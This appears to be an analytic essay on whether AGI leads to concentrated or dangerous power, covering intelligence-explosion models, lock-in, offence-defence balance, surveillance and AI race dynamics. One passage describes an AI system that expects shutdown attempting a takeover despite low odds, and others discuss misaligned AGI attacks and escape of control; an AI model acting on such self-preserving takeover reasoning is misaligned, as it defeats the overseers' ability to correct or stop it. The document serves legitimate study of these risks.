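Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AGI that writes one research paper a month. The number of chips stays fixed, but after two papers the software is efficient enough for them to run two AGIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AGIs need three months for the six papers, and four AGIs need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows even though the number of AGIs keeps growing. If each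 doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. In reality, physical limits would eventually stop the process.

Forethought expresses the difference as a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers do it. Each doubling therefore takes

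2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, that is, if each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of software. At *r* = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. At *r* = 0.7, each takes 35% longer, but if the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

The value of *r* matters a great deal to a rival. Suppose that two companies have the same chips, that the leader fully automates its research four months before its rival, and that each company's software takes a month to double for the first time after it automates. Forethought's model then implies these gaps in software:

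| *r* | Leader's advantage when the rival automates | Advantage four months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 times | 3 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 1.2 | 31 times | about 7,600 times |

When *r* is 0.7, the leader slows down first and the rival closes much of the gap, but when *r* is 1.2, the same four-month delay gives the leader a growing advantage. The figure of 7,600 assumes that *r* stays constant and nothing else gets in the way, so it is not a forecast. Still, a modest difference in *r* could determine whether a lead fades or becomes decisive.

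Nobody knows *r* precisely enough. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem. Forethought raises the figure to between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole, because these estimates leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after training. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power was also growing while they made this progress. Forethought considers a software explosion reasonably likely, but is not confident either way. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) object that such claims rest on weak data and on models that may have the wrong form, and they call for experiments to settle the matter.

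Even if research speeds up sharply when AI takes it over, progress could then either accelerate or slow down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up and what happens afterwards as separate parameters. Forethought guesses that software now doubles about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two.

### Limits on experiments and training

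A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips would have too little compute to test all their ideas. How much this would slow it down depends on how far good thinking can replace experiments. Forethought thinks it can to some extent. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments better and stop them as soon as the result is clear. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment also needs less compute.

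But some algorithms may only be worth using on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training became about 2.5 times more efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. In the extreme case they describe, once algorithms make full use of the available compute, capability stops rising until the developer adds chips. A leader in that position could automate all its research and still need to wait for its next data centre before its models improved.

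Training a new model can also take months. Forethought argues that developers could use part of any efficiency improvement to train faster. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

Progress is also limited if AI can do only part of the research. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Even if the cost of that process fell to zero, the run would still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI cannot yet improve. A spurt might still last long enough for a leader to take drastic action.

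### The evidence in 2026

Forethought's condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues assess the present, when AI does only some of the research, by multiplying three quantities. The feedback loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

- *The return to research* is how much software efficiency grows relative to research effort, and plays the role of Forethought's *r*. They put it at 1, because both have grown about threefold a year.
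- *The response of capability to efficiency* is about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold (*e*-fold) increase in efficiency. They infer this from how scores rise with training compute.
- *The response of research to capability* is how much one more index point adds to research productivity. Nobody has measured it well.

The product exceeds 1 only if the last quantity is more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To check this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, while 15% per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold, so the loop does not yet sustain itself.

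The margin would disappear if efficiency grew tenfold a year, an engineers' estimate that the paper also lists, while research effort still grew threefold. The return to research would then be 2.1, and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the observed 9%. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, but a weak basis for predicting the next few years.

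The loop also appears to be getting stronger. Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

The leading AI model changes often, which suggests that no company has a self-reinforcing lead so far. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

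Some of these changes mean little. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 161.0, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. The index also cannot include models that companies keep secret. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, so the lead has only passed between companies in one country. Chinese models were an average of seven months behind.

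More importantly, turnover at today's pace of progress is weak evidence of what would happen at a much faster one. A seven-week lead puts the leader's software ahead by a factor of 1.2 if software doubles every six months, and by a factor of 128 if it doubles every week. Rivals would also lose some of the ways they now catch up if the leader's best researchers were unreleased models. But if several companies automated their research within weeks of each other and *r* was below 1, they might keep overtaking each other as they do now.

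### From better software to industry and armies

Even a very large lead in software might not bring much power at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capability, which helps with AI research, from "broad" capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. AI systems could become extremely good at problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, but improve slowly at messier work. A leader might then have superb algorithms but only slightly better engineers, generals or diplomats.

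Physical constraints still limit how quickly broadly capable AI can have an effect. Factories need machines, power and permits, and existing factories have to make the equipment for the first new ones. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Politics can also cause delays. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026.

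How long it takes to outgrow everyone else depends heavily on starting size. A country with a quarter of the world's output would match everyone else combined after its output doubled 1.6 times relative to theirs. A company with a thousandth would need ten doublings. If each doubling took a year, the country would need about 19 months and the company a decade, during which everyone could see what was happening. A small but technically brilliant project would have to find a route to dominance that needs few factories, such as sabotage, persuasion or an alliance with a government. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power, but they don't estimate how large.

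### Which project could become a world government

*AGI and World Government* assumes that developers can make AGI obey. The governing board of the first AGI project would then decide the purpose of its systems and of any later systems they build. If those systems quickly led to superintelligence and nobody intervened in time, the board would effectively rule the world, even if nobody had planned it. The board could give power back, for instance by publishing the model, but only if it chose to. Forethought published the argument as work in progress and says its conclusions are weakly held.

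Forethought considers a private company the least likely project to end up in this position. The company's government starts with far more physical force, can monitor what the company is doing, and can take it over once its power becomes obvious. A national government has no authority above it, so other countries would have to restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need until it shared access to the model. A consortium of governments would be even harder to restrain because it would have more force, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer strong opponents outside.

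The claim about companies is plausible, but it depends on officials noticing in time and understanding what they see. It is also not very comforting, because seizing the company would create a government project, which Forethought warns would start in haste and without other countries.

Forethought prefers a consortium of democracies if the first project is going to become a world government. A consortium may be more likely to gain that much power, but its members could oppose any one government that turned authoritarian. Forethought counts this in a consortium's favour without claiming that a consortium is best overall. It recommends a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after some years, as the founders of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries do not have vastly more votes per person than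 large ones. If each person had a vote instead, a country could seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens. The project would give countries outside it major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, so that they had less reason to attack it.

The case for leaving most countries out is more doubtful. Forethought argues that the United States would never give up enough power to a global democracy, which is probably true. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters adds eight orders of magnitude to the number of people represented, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. But that last step would include most of humanity, and people may care more about having a vote themselves than about how diverse the voters are.

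### Could such a government last forever?

Dictatorships change because dictators die, their successors disagree, and officials and soldiers eventually stop obeying. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, that AGI could remove these causes of change. "Lock-in" means that a distribution of power or values can no longer be reversed. They conclude that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

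They argue that an institution could store a detailed digital record of its values, or even the minds that hold them, and keep copies in many places. A written constitution, by contrast, is short, and later generations reinterpret it. The institution could then have AGI systems carry out its values. Unlike human officials, these systems need not age or retire, and the institution could compare them with the stored originals and replace any that had drifted. If the institution also had uncontested economic and military power, no outsider could overthrow it, and loyal AGI systems would not rebel.

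Copies help because errors rarely corrupt most of them at once. If each of nine copies independently has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that a majority are corrupt is about one in 80 million. A lasting institution needs odds like that because, to have an even chance of surviving a million years, its chance of failing in any one year must be below about one in 1.4 million.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption of independence. Identical systems share the same flaws, so one bad argument or unforeseen situation might mislead all of them at once. Voting between copies catches random damage but not a mistake in the original. The institution would also have to apply its values to circumstances its founders never imagined. It could consult stored copies of the founders, but they might disagree or change their minds as they learned more. The argument also assumes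 that AGI systems would stay loyal for longer than humans have existed, but in 2026 developers could not reliably keep AI systems within their orders for a single task.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly about what would be possible. Someone would still have to gain enough power to set up such an institution and want it to last. The founders might prefer to leave room for change, or be too divided to agree on more than temporary rules. Rivals with comparable AGI could also keep any one institution from becoming secure enough to last.

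If they are right, though, lock-in changes Friederich's argument that a benevolent first operator would eventually give way to a worse one. A benevolent government that could preserve its values would avoid that risk, but a bad first operator could make its rule permanent. Lock-in would matter even if it lasted far less than a million years. A regime that survived for two centuries because its officials never defected would be a disaster for everyone living under it.

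## Whether one hostile holder is enough: attack against defence

If no holder becomes dominant enough to stop the others, the number of AGI holders can keep growing, and eventually one of them may want to cause a catastrophe. Whether it could do so depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose again that each of *N* holders has the same yearly chance *h* of launching a catastrophic attack. The yearly risk of at least one attack is then 1 − (1 − *h*)^*N*. If *h* is 0.1%, this risk is 63% for a thousand holders, 50% for 693 and about 0.5% for five. For a thousand holders to be as safe as five, each would have to be 200 times less likely to attack.

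Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if many people can each take some action on their own, the chance that somebody takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. This can happen even if nobody is malicious. In what he describes as a "unilateralist's curse", people share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, so a very unwise action still happens if one of them wrongly thinks it is wise. A well-meaning holder could start a disastrous war because it overestimated its chances of carrying out a bloodless pivotal act.

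The formula treats holders as independent, but a war scare would make many of them more dangerous at once. Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis year, in which each holder has a 1% chance of attacking, and that nobody attacks in other years. The average is still 0.1% per holder per year. With five holders, the yearly risk of an attack hardly changes. With a thousand, it falls from 63% to 10%, because the attacks fall in the same few years. The formula therefore exaggerates how quickly disaster would come when there are many holders. But the risk for a thousand holders over ten years would still be 65%, and defenders in a crisis year would face about ten attacks rather than one.

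Holders also differ in how likely they are to attack. A single holder with a 50% chance of attacking creates the same risk of at least one attack as 693 independent holders with a 0.1% chance each, so who the holders are can matter more than how many there are. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction even if punishment were certain, for reasons such as hatred, delusion or curiosity. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If holders were a random sample of humanity and the rate were exactly one in a million, a thousand holders would have only a 0.1% chance of including such a person, and a million holders would have a 63% chance. Holders will not be a random sample, and people who seek power may be worse than average. Still, a few hundred holders would be dangerous mainly because of ordinary motives such as fear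 and ambition, while millions of holders would almost certainly include some whom no threat could deter.

Finally, the formula counts every attack as a success. If defenders stop 99 of every 100 attacks, the yearly risk with a thousand holders falls from 63% to 1%. Some attackers may try even when they will probably fail. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) argues that an AI system that expects its developers to shut it down might attempt a takeover with a low chance of success, since otherwise it is sure to lose. A human holder who expects to lose power might reason the same way. Failed attempts would at least warn everyone else.

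### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost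 to themselves.

Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at harm as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade. He puts 15% at more than double the share of humanity that died in both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. He chose a low threshold because people might accept drastic measures to prevent a disaster of that size, even if billions would survive it.

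He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- *Easy nukes* (type 1): individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody would need to coordinate the attacks, because hundreds of people would each destroy a city for reasons of their own.
- *Safe first strike* (type 2a): a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it. The Cold War would have been like this if each side could have destroyed all the other's nuclear weapons by attacking first.
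- *Worse global warming* (type 2b): a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- *Surprising strangelets* (type 0): a technology has a hidden danger, and well-coordinated, responsible people set off a disaster by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Obedient AGI could create either of the first two types. It might resemble easy nukes if millions of people have it, or a safe first strike if only a few states do. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might produce a safe first strike.

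An attack that is destructive enough can create a type 1 vulnerability even if it isn't very easy. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

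Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be attackers would help much, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new technology would require to devastate civilisation. If that number is equally likely to lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, halving the number of would-be attackers (a reduction of 0.3 of an order of magnitude) would make the difference in only about 7.5% of cases. Bostrom himself estimates that it would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. Screening works better while a dangerous technology is new and only a small, identifiable group can use it. With AGI, that would be the period before open-weight models catch up.

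Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In his essay *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has never seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or any similar means, though people often claim this. He also worries that extreme, unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy. The lack of data is a good reason not to treat the trend as established. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because AGI would be a new source of expertise for people who previously had to find or become experts.

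### Surveillance, and who controls it

Bostrom argues that to stabilise a vulnerable world in general, governments would need both extremely effective policing within countries and effective governance between them. They would need the policing to stop individuals and the global governance to stop states from attacking. If a single malicious act could kill billions, even one state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

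Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also argues that governments might have to build it in advance, because a scientific paper or a blog post could reveal an easy method of mass destruction with only hours or days of warning, while the system would take years to build.

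Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even if the system were kept on standby, a later government could switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He leaves open whether this could work in practice, and whether the protection would be worth the risk.

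In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd considers a loose coalition of AGI systems and their owners that would watch the whole world for new AGI projects. Encryption might let it do so without destroying everyone's privacy, but Herd doesn't know whether that is possible.

AGI makes the problem with surveillance worse. Human secret police need many people to watch and make arrests, and some of them may refuse. Obedient AI could do most of the watching for whoever controls it. Bostrom's remedy could also come from a single dominant superpower, which he says would be enough to prevent devastation. That would replace the danger of too many holders with the danger of too few. This is a strong reason to find out first how much ordinary defence could achieve.

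### When both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how this balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. This matters for AI because cheap AI labour would let both sides do more of what they already do.

They begin with a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect if it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. They can then increase *A* and *D* together, in a fixed ratio, and see who benefits. In one of their models, both sides search a computer system for software flaws. If the attacker finds a flaw that the defender has missed, the attacker can use it. If the defender finds it too, the attacker cannot. With *V* flaws in total, and one unit of effort per flaw found, the attacker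 can expect to have

min(*V*, *A*) × (*V* − min(*V*, *D*)) / *V*

usable flaws. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
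| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones. Later the defender benefits, because it has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps along a long border, where an invader can concentrate its forces and break through, but a large enough army can cover the whole border. Their example is the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border. Germany invaded around it in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have extended the line far enough to stop the invasion.

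More investment eventually favours defence if defenders can cover every point of attack and an attack on a fully covered point fails. Missile defence probably does not meet the first condition. If a defender fires one missile at each missile approaching a ship, each has a 90% chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, then on average one hits when each side fires ten and ten hit when each side fires a hundred. Defenders cannot fill the sky with missiles because the missiles would interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms of defensive drones might be able to fill the space around a target, but they are unsure.

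The software model is encouraging for the long run, but it leaves out several things that matter for catastrophic attacks. It assumes no new flaws appear during the search, but in practice defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. It treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, but users may take weeks or longer to install a repair. It also counts flaws, whereas a catastrophic attack might need only one. In the table's second-to-last row, the defender has found nine flaws out of ten, and the attacker still has a 90% chance of finding the one that remains.

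More attackers also make the defender's job harder. Suppose the defender has found five of the ten flaws. One attacker who finds five at random can expect 2.5 of them to be usable, because the defender missed them. Five such attackers, searching separately, can expect to find 4.8 of the five flaws the defender missed.

On the other hand, Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may be more likely than human experts to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. If attackers and defenders all used the same downloaded model, the defender might find most of the flaws the attackers could find. The defender would find a smaller share of them if a hostile holder had a better, private model.

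### When the attacker chooses the field

Even if defence wins in most fields, an attacker can choose a field where it doesn't. Eli Tyre builds an argument on this in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, which asks when the world would need a pre-emptive pivotal act. Tyre is writing about misaligned AI systems, but the argument applies equally to an obedient system with a hostile owner.

By Tyre's reasoning, a pre-emptive act is necessary if powerful AI systems have some way of fighting that meets two conditions:

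- It favours attack over defence, or it favours the more intelligent side over the side with more resources.
- An attacker can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

Nuclear weapons meet the first condition but not the second. They need scarce uranium and are difficult to develop, so other countries have been able to limit them to about nine states. If no way of fighting met both conditions, many reasonably obedient AI systems could defend the world against even the most powerful one, provided it was not too far ahead and the defending systems did not collude.

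Tyre thinks both conditions probably hold. An attacker needs only one field that favours attack, while defenders have to hold every field. Even if defence has the advantage when AGI first appears, the next generation of AI may develop new weapons within months and change the balance again.

One reader of a draft objected that very few weapons have ever strongly favoured attack. Russia could choose any method it liked against Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. A weapon that does favour attack may do so in only one part of a war. German submarines did great damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war. The objection exposes a gap in Tyre's argument. Even if one field favours the attacker, winning there must also be enough to win overall, or at least to cause a catastrophe.

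Tyre was unsure how to answer, but offered two possible explanations for the historical record. One is that most attackers want to take something rather than destroy everything. Russia, for example, could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that were its aim. The other is that one-sided conflicts end quickly or never start, so people mostly remember the evenly matched ones. The first explanation is awkward for Tyre, though, because it implies that most hostile holders would have little use for the most destructive weapons.

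Steve Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, reached a conclusion similar to Tyre's in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* According to Herd, Byrnes concentrates on ruthless attacks that misaligned AGI could make before society has had time to strengthen its defences, especially attacks that provoke a full nuclear exchange. Herd thinks this less likely, because he expects AGI to follow orders and the first groups that control it to avoid apocalyptic attacks. His second reason applies only to those first groups, so it gives little comfort once there are hundreds of holders.

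Others conclude from the long historical record that defence usually keeps up. Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues this from death rates in conflict, which show no clear trend over the centuries despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. That seems right, since the number of deaths also depends on how often people fight, and a weapon that guaranteed victory might produce quick surrenders and few deaths. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay adds that the evidence is partly circular, because nobody would be here to study the balance if it had ever shifted far enough to wipe out humanity.

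Another commenter thinks military history is the wrong comparison altogether. They argue that an opponent more capable than people would be more like an invasive species or a new pathogen, which can overwhelm a population that has no defence against it. That comparison fits a conflict between AI and humans better than one between humans who all have AI, because defenders who have AI share the new ability.

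*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears of a badly upset balance to forecasts that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. High prices led oil companies to find more oil, and attacks can likewise lead the threatened parties to spend more on defence. This probably does happen with ordinary crime and hacking, where defenders learn from many small attacks. The argument is much less reassuring when the first attack kills a large part of the population. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance (pt. 1)* notes that people usually make technologies safer by trying early versions and correcting the problems, which they can't do with a potentially catastrophic one. It also denies that there is a single offence-defence balance, and Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly define a balance only for a particular aim, kind of conflict and set of opponents. We may therefore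 learn very little about software or disease from the history of land wars.

### Helping defenders first

If some technologies favour defence, people could try to develop those sooner, which Bostrom calls "differential technological development". Even if somebody will eventually invent every possible weapon, it is better for the protection to come first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has a similar but broader programme. He wants developers to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against epidemics, and to choose ones that do not depend on a powerful central authority. If this worked, the world could have many holders of advanced AI without mass surveillance.

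Buterin's programme and Tyre's argument conflict only if attackers keep the advantage in some field whatever defenders do. Bostrom warns that such fields may exist, because protection could be much harder to develop than the weapon, or attack could keep its advantage even when both technologies are mature. In that case, faster work on defence would gain time, which might still be valuable, but would not make the world safe.

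Cybersecurity offers the most evidence so far, but nearly all of it is about attackers. AISI's tests on simulated networks show that AI can carry out long attacks at low cost. AISI also found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software flaws on its own. These are large advances for attackers, but they reveal little about how attack compares with defence, because a test on a fixed network cannot show what its owner would have fixed beforehand with an equally good model. The ability to break into a network is also far short of the ability to kill 15% of humanity.

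Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release to the public at first. Through Project Glasswing it gave early access to organisations that run important software and infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, so they could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, this raises *D* before *A*. Suppose an attacker will find five of the flaws in the ten-flaw system. The attacker can expect 2.5 usable flaws if the defender has also found five, but only one if a head start lets the defender find eight.

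The head start may be too short, however. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, while leading models are likely to advance substantially within months. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity, which also suggests that defenders have little time. Glasswing shows that a developer can give defenders a head start, but not yet that they can finish the work in time. A small hospital that is not a partner benefits only if a partner repairs software the hospital uses and the hospital then installs the repair. The arrangement also relies on the leading developer wanting to help. If a hostile holder reached a new level of ability first, defenders would get no early access.

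### Biology

Biology may favour attack more than any other field. A pathogen can spread without further help, while defenders have to protect people everywhere. Preparing an attack could also be harder to notice than building an army. But AI can supply only knowledge and advice, so somebody still has to do difficult laboratory work.

A randomised trial published in 2026, with 153 participants, tested whether AI helped novices with such work and found no significant effect on its primary outcome. The trial provides direct evidence of what people can do in a laboratory, which a written test of an AI model's knowledge cannot. Its result counts against the claim that the AI of the time had already turned beginners into capable biologists.

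The result has little bearing on AGI, though. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has yet tested those of 2026. A trial of that size can also miss a moderate benefit, particularly if few people succeed with or without help. Its participants were novices, whereas the holder of an AGI might employ trained scientists or eventually use robots. It is even weaker evidence about the offence-defence balance, because it measured only one obstacle for an attacker and not how well anyone could contain an outbreak.

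Defenders have plenty of room to improve. Bostrom suggests better monitoring of disease outbreaks, stronger public health systems and better air filtration, all of which would also help against natural diseases. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines, and requiring background checks for people in certain laboratories. These restrictions would give defenders some control over the physical steps of an attack even if the attacker's AI complies with every request, but they would do less against a government with its own laboratories.

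A small holder, months behind the leaders and with a thousandth of their chips, would probably lose a drone war or a contest to find software flaws. It would be most dangerous in a field where a cheap, covert attack could do enormous harm, and biology is the most plausible such field known. So one hostile holder might be enough to do such harm, even if the largest holders could defend against almost every other kind of attack.

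Few holders would want to start a pandemic, since it would probably reach their own people too. That reluctance gives some protection when the holders are five governments. It would not be enough if millions of people could download an AGI able to guide them through starting a pandemic, because Bostrom's one person in a million would probably be among them.

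## Why holders race, and whether they can slow down together

Defenders need time to repair software and prepare for epidemics, and developers need time to make AGI obey reliably. Everyone might be better off if the leading projects slowed down enough to give them that time. But a project that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

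### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, put this temptation into a small mathematical model. A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be very powerful. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

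*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference to the danger, because only the winner's AI counts.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

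Precautions can lower a score by at most 1, so *µ* measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, a team that skips every precaution will rarely overtake a more skilled one. If *µ* is close to 0, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, and all the teams end up taking almost none.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or the other's. In equilibrium, both choose a safety level of 0.75. If one team cut its level to 0.74, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.75, more than losing, so the better chance of winning would raise the team's expected payoff by 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in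 those cases its AI would now be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. That would lower its expected payoff by the same 0.005, so neither team has a reason to change its level.

The general solution is *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the chance of disaster is 25%. Both teams would do better if both took full precautions, because each would still win half the time and its AI would always work. But either team could then gain by taking slightly more risk than the other.

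### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. In the example this is *x*/2, so a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.6 and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2. The more capable team still wins. The winner's capability averages 1, so its average safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster doubles to 50%.

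If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. It would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. If the teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance is 52%.

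The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for *µ* = 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, and less enmity makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a weak team does not know that it needs to gamble and a leader does not know that a rival is close behind.

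Once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. At *e* = 0.5 in the table, sharing this information lowers the risk slightly, but as *µ* grows, secrecy becomes safer. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but it can then win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely. When everyone's capability is public, a leader takes risks whenever a rival is close, which remains fairly common.

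Adding teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams but 1.3% for five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think that merging teams would usually help more than dividing them. They also recommend joint projects and shared discoveries to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can hinder trust. But merging leaves fewer people in control of the result, a drawback outside the model.

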